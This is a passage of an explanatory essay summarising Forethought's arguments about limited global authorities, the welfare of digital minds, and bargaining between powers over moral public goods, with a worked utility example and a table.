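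The most useful rules for preventing large-scale suffering would probably be bans on torture and conquest, plus a right to leave. The right to leave would let people benefit from the variety of societies around them. It would do little for digital minds, however, because their makers could design them never to complain, as Forethought points out. Inspectors would have to check how such minds were treated, and an authority that could do that everywhere would no longer be very limited.

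The authority would also need enough force to stop one offender but not enough to rule everybody. Suppose there are ten equally strong powers and the authority is twice as strong as each. It could defeat a single cruel power, and any three powers together could defeat it if it became a tyranny. But if a common pressure turned seven of the ten harsh, they could overpower the authority even if the other three helped it. A limited authority therefore protects better against a rare sadist than against highly correlated values.

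Common rules can also make things worse. The United States began as a limited union of very different societies, and its Constitution required the free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. If the free states had been separate countries, they might have given those people refuge. The union abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war that left the central government much stronger.

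### Bargains between powers that disagree

Powers with different values can still help each other achieve their goals. If most powers care little about digital minds and would give up little by treating them well, a minority that cares could offer them something in return for doing so. But Forethought finds that such bargains may achieve less when each side wants as much as possible of something different. If two equal powers found a project that suited both almost perfectly, each would get at most twice what it could have achieved alone.

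The gains can be much larger with the kind of shared good described earlier, which many people value slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In one example, ten billion people share 100 trillion dollars. Each person's satisfaction is:

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

x is what the person spends on ordinary comforts, y is what they spend on a private project, such as simulated copies of themselves, and g is the total everyone spends on the shared good. The table shows how the person would divide the money.

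| Who decides | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on a private project gives its owner 0.025 units of satisfaction. If everyone gave a dollar to the shared good, the total would be ten billion dollars, which would give each person 0.05 units, even though each person values a dollar spent on their own project five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

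Each person would rather let the others pay for a shared good. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if a single person refuses. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope to be among those who don't pay. With advanced technology, people might alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to sign. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. This is another argument for a limited authority and against a world of millions of independent states.

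The result depends on what people want. If they spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes whatever the price, as many seem to do now, coordination changes nothing. Dividing power can even reduce spending on the shared good. If everyone wants a galaxy of their own before anything else, a thousand powerholders will take a thousand galaxies that a dictator would mostly have left for the shared good.

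Even a dictator might fund a shared good because of what Forethought calls evidential cooperation in large worlds. If many distant civilisations reason as the dictator does, the dictator's choice is evidence of what they will choose. A dictator who pays for the shared good can then expect the others to pay too, and one who leaves it to others should expect them to do the same. This works only for rulers who accept the reasoning.

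Powers may also share cruel goals. Forethought mentions sadism and excessive punishment as possible common goals, and the survey about creating a hell gives some reason to take excessive punishment seriously. Bargaining also allows threats. A power that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless one that does care hands over some of its resources. Forethought thinks coordination would probably still leave most people better off by their own standards, but it might leave those who care mainly about preventing suffering worse off.

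### Would less competition mean more variety?

These remedies assume that powers will stay different, or become more so, once the pressure on them eases. Hanson doubts this.
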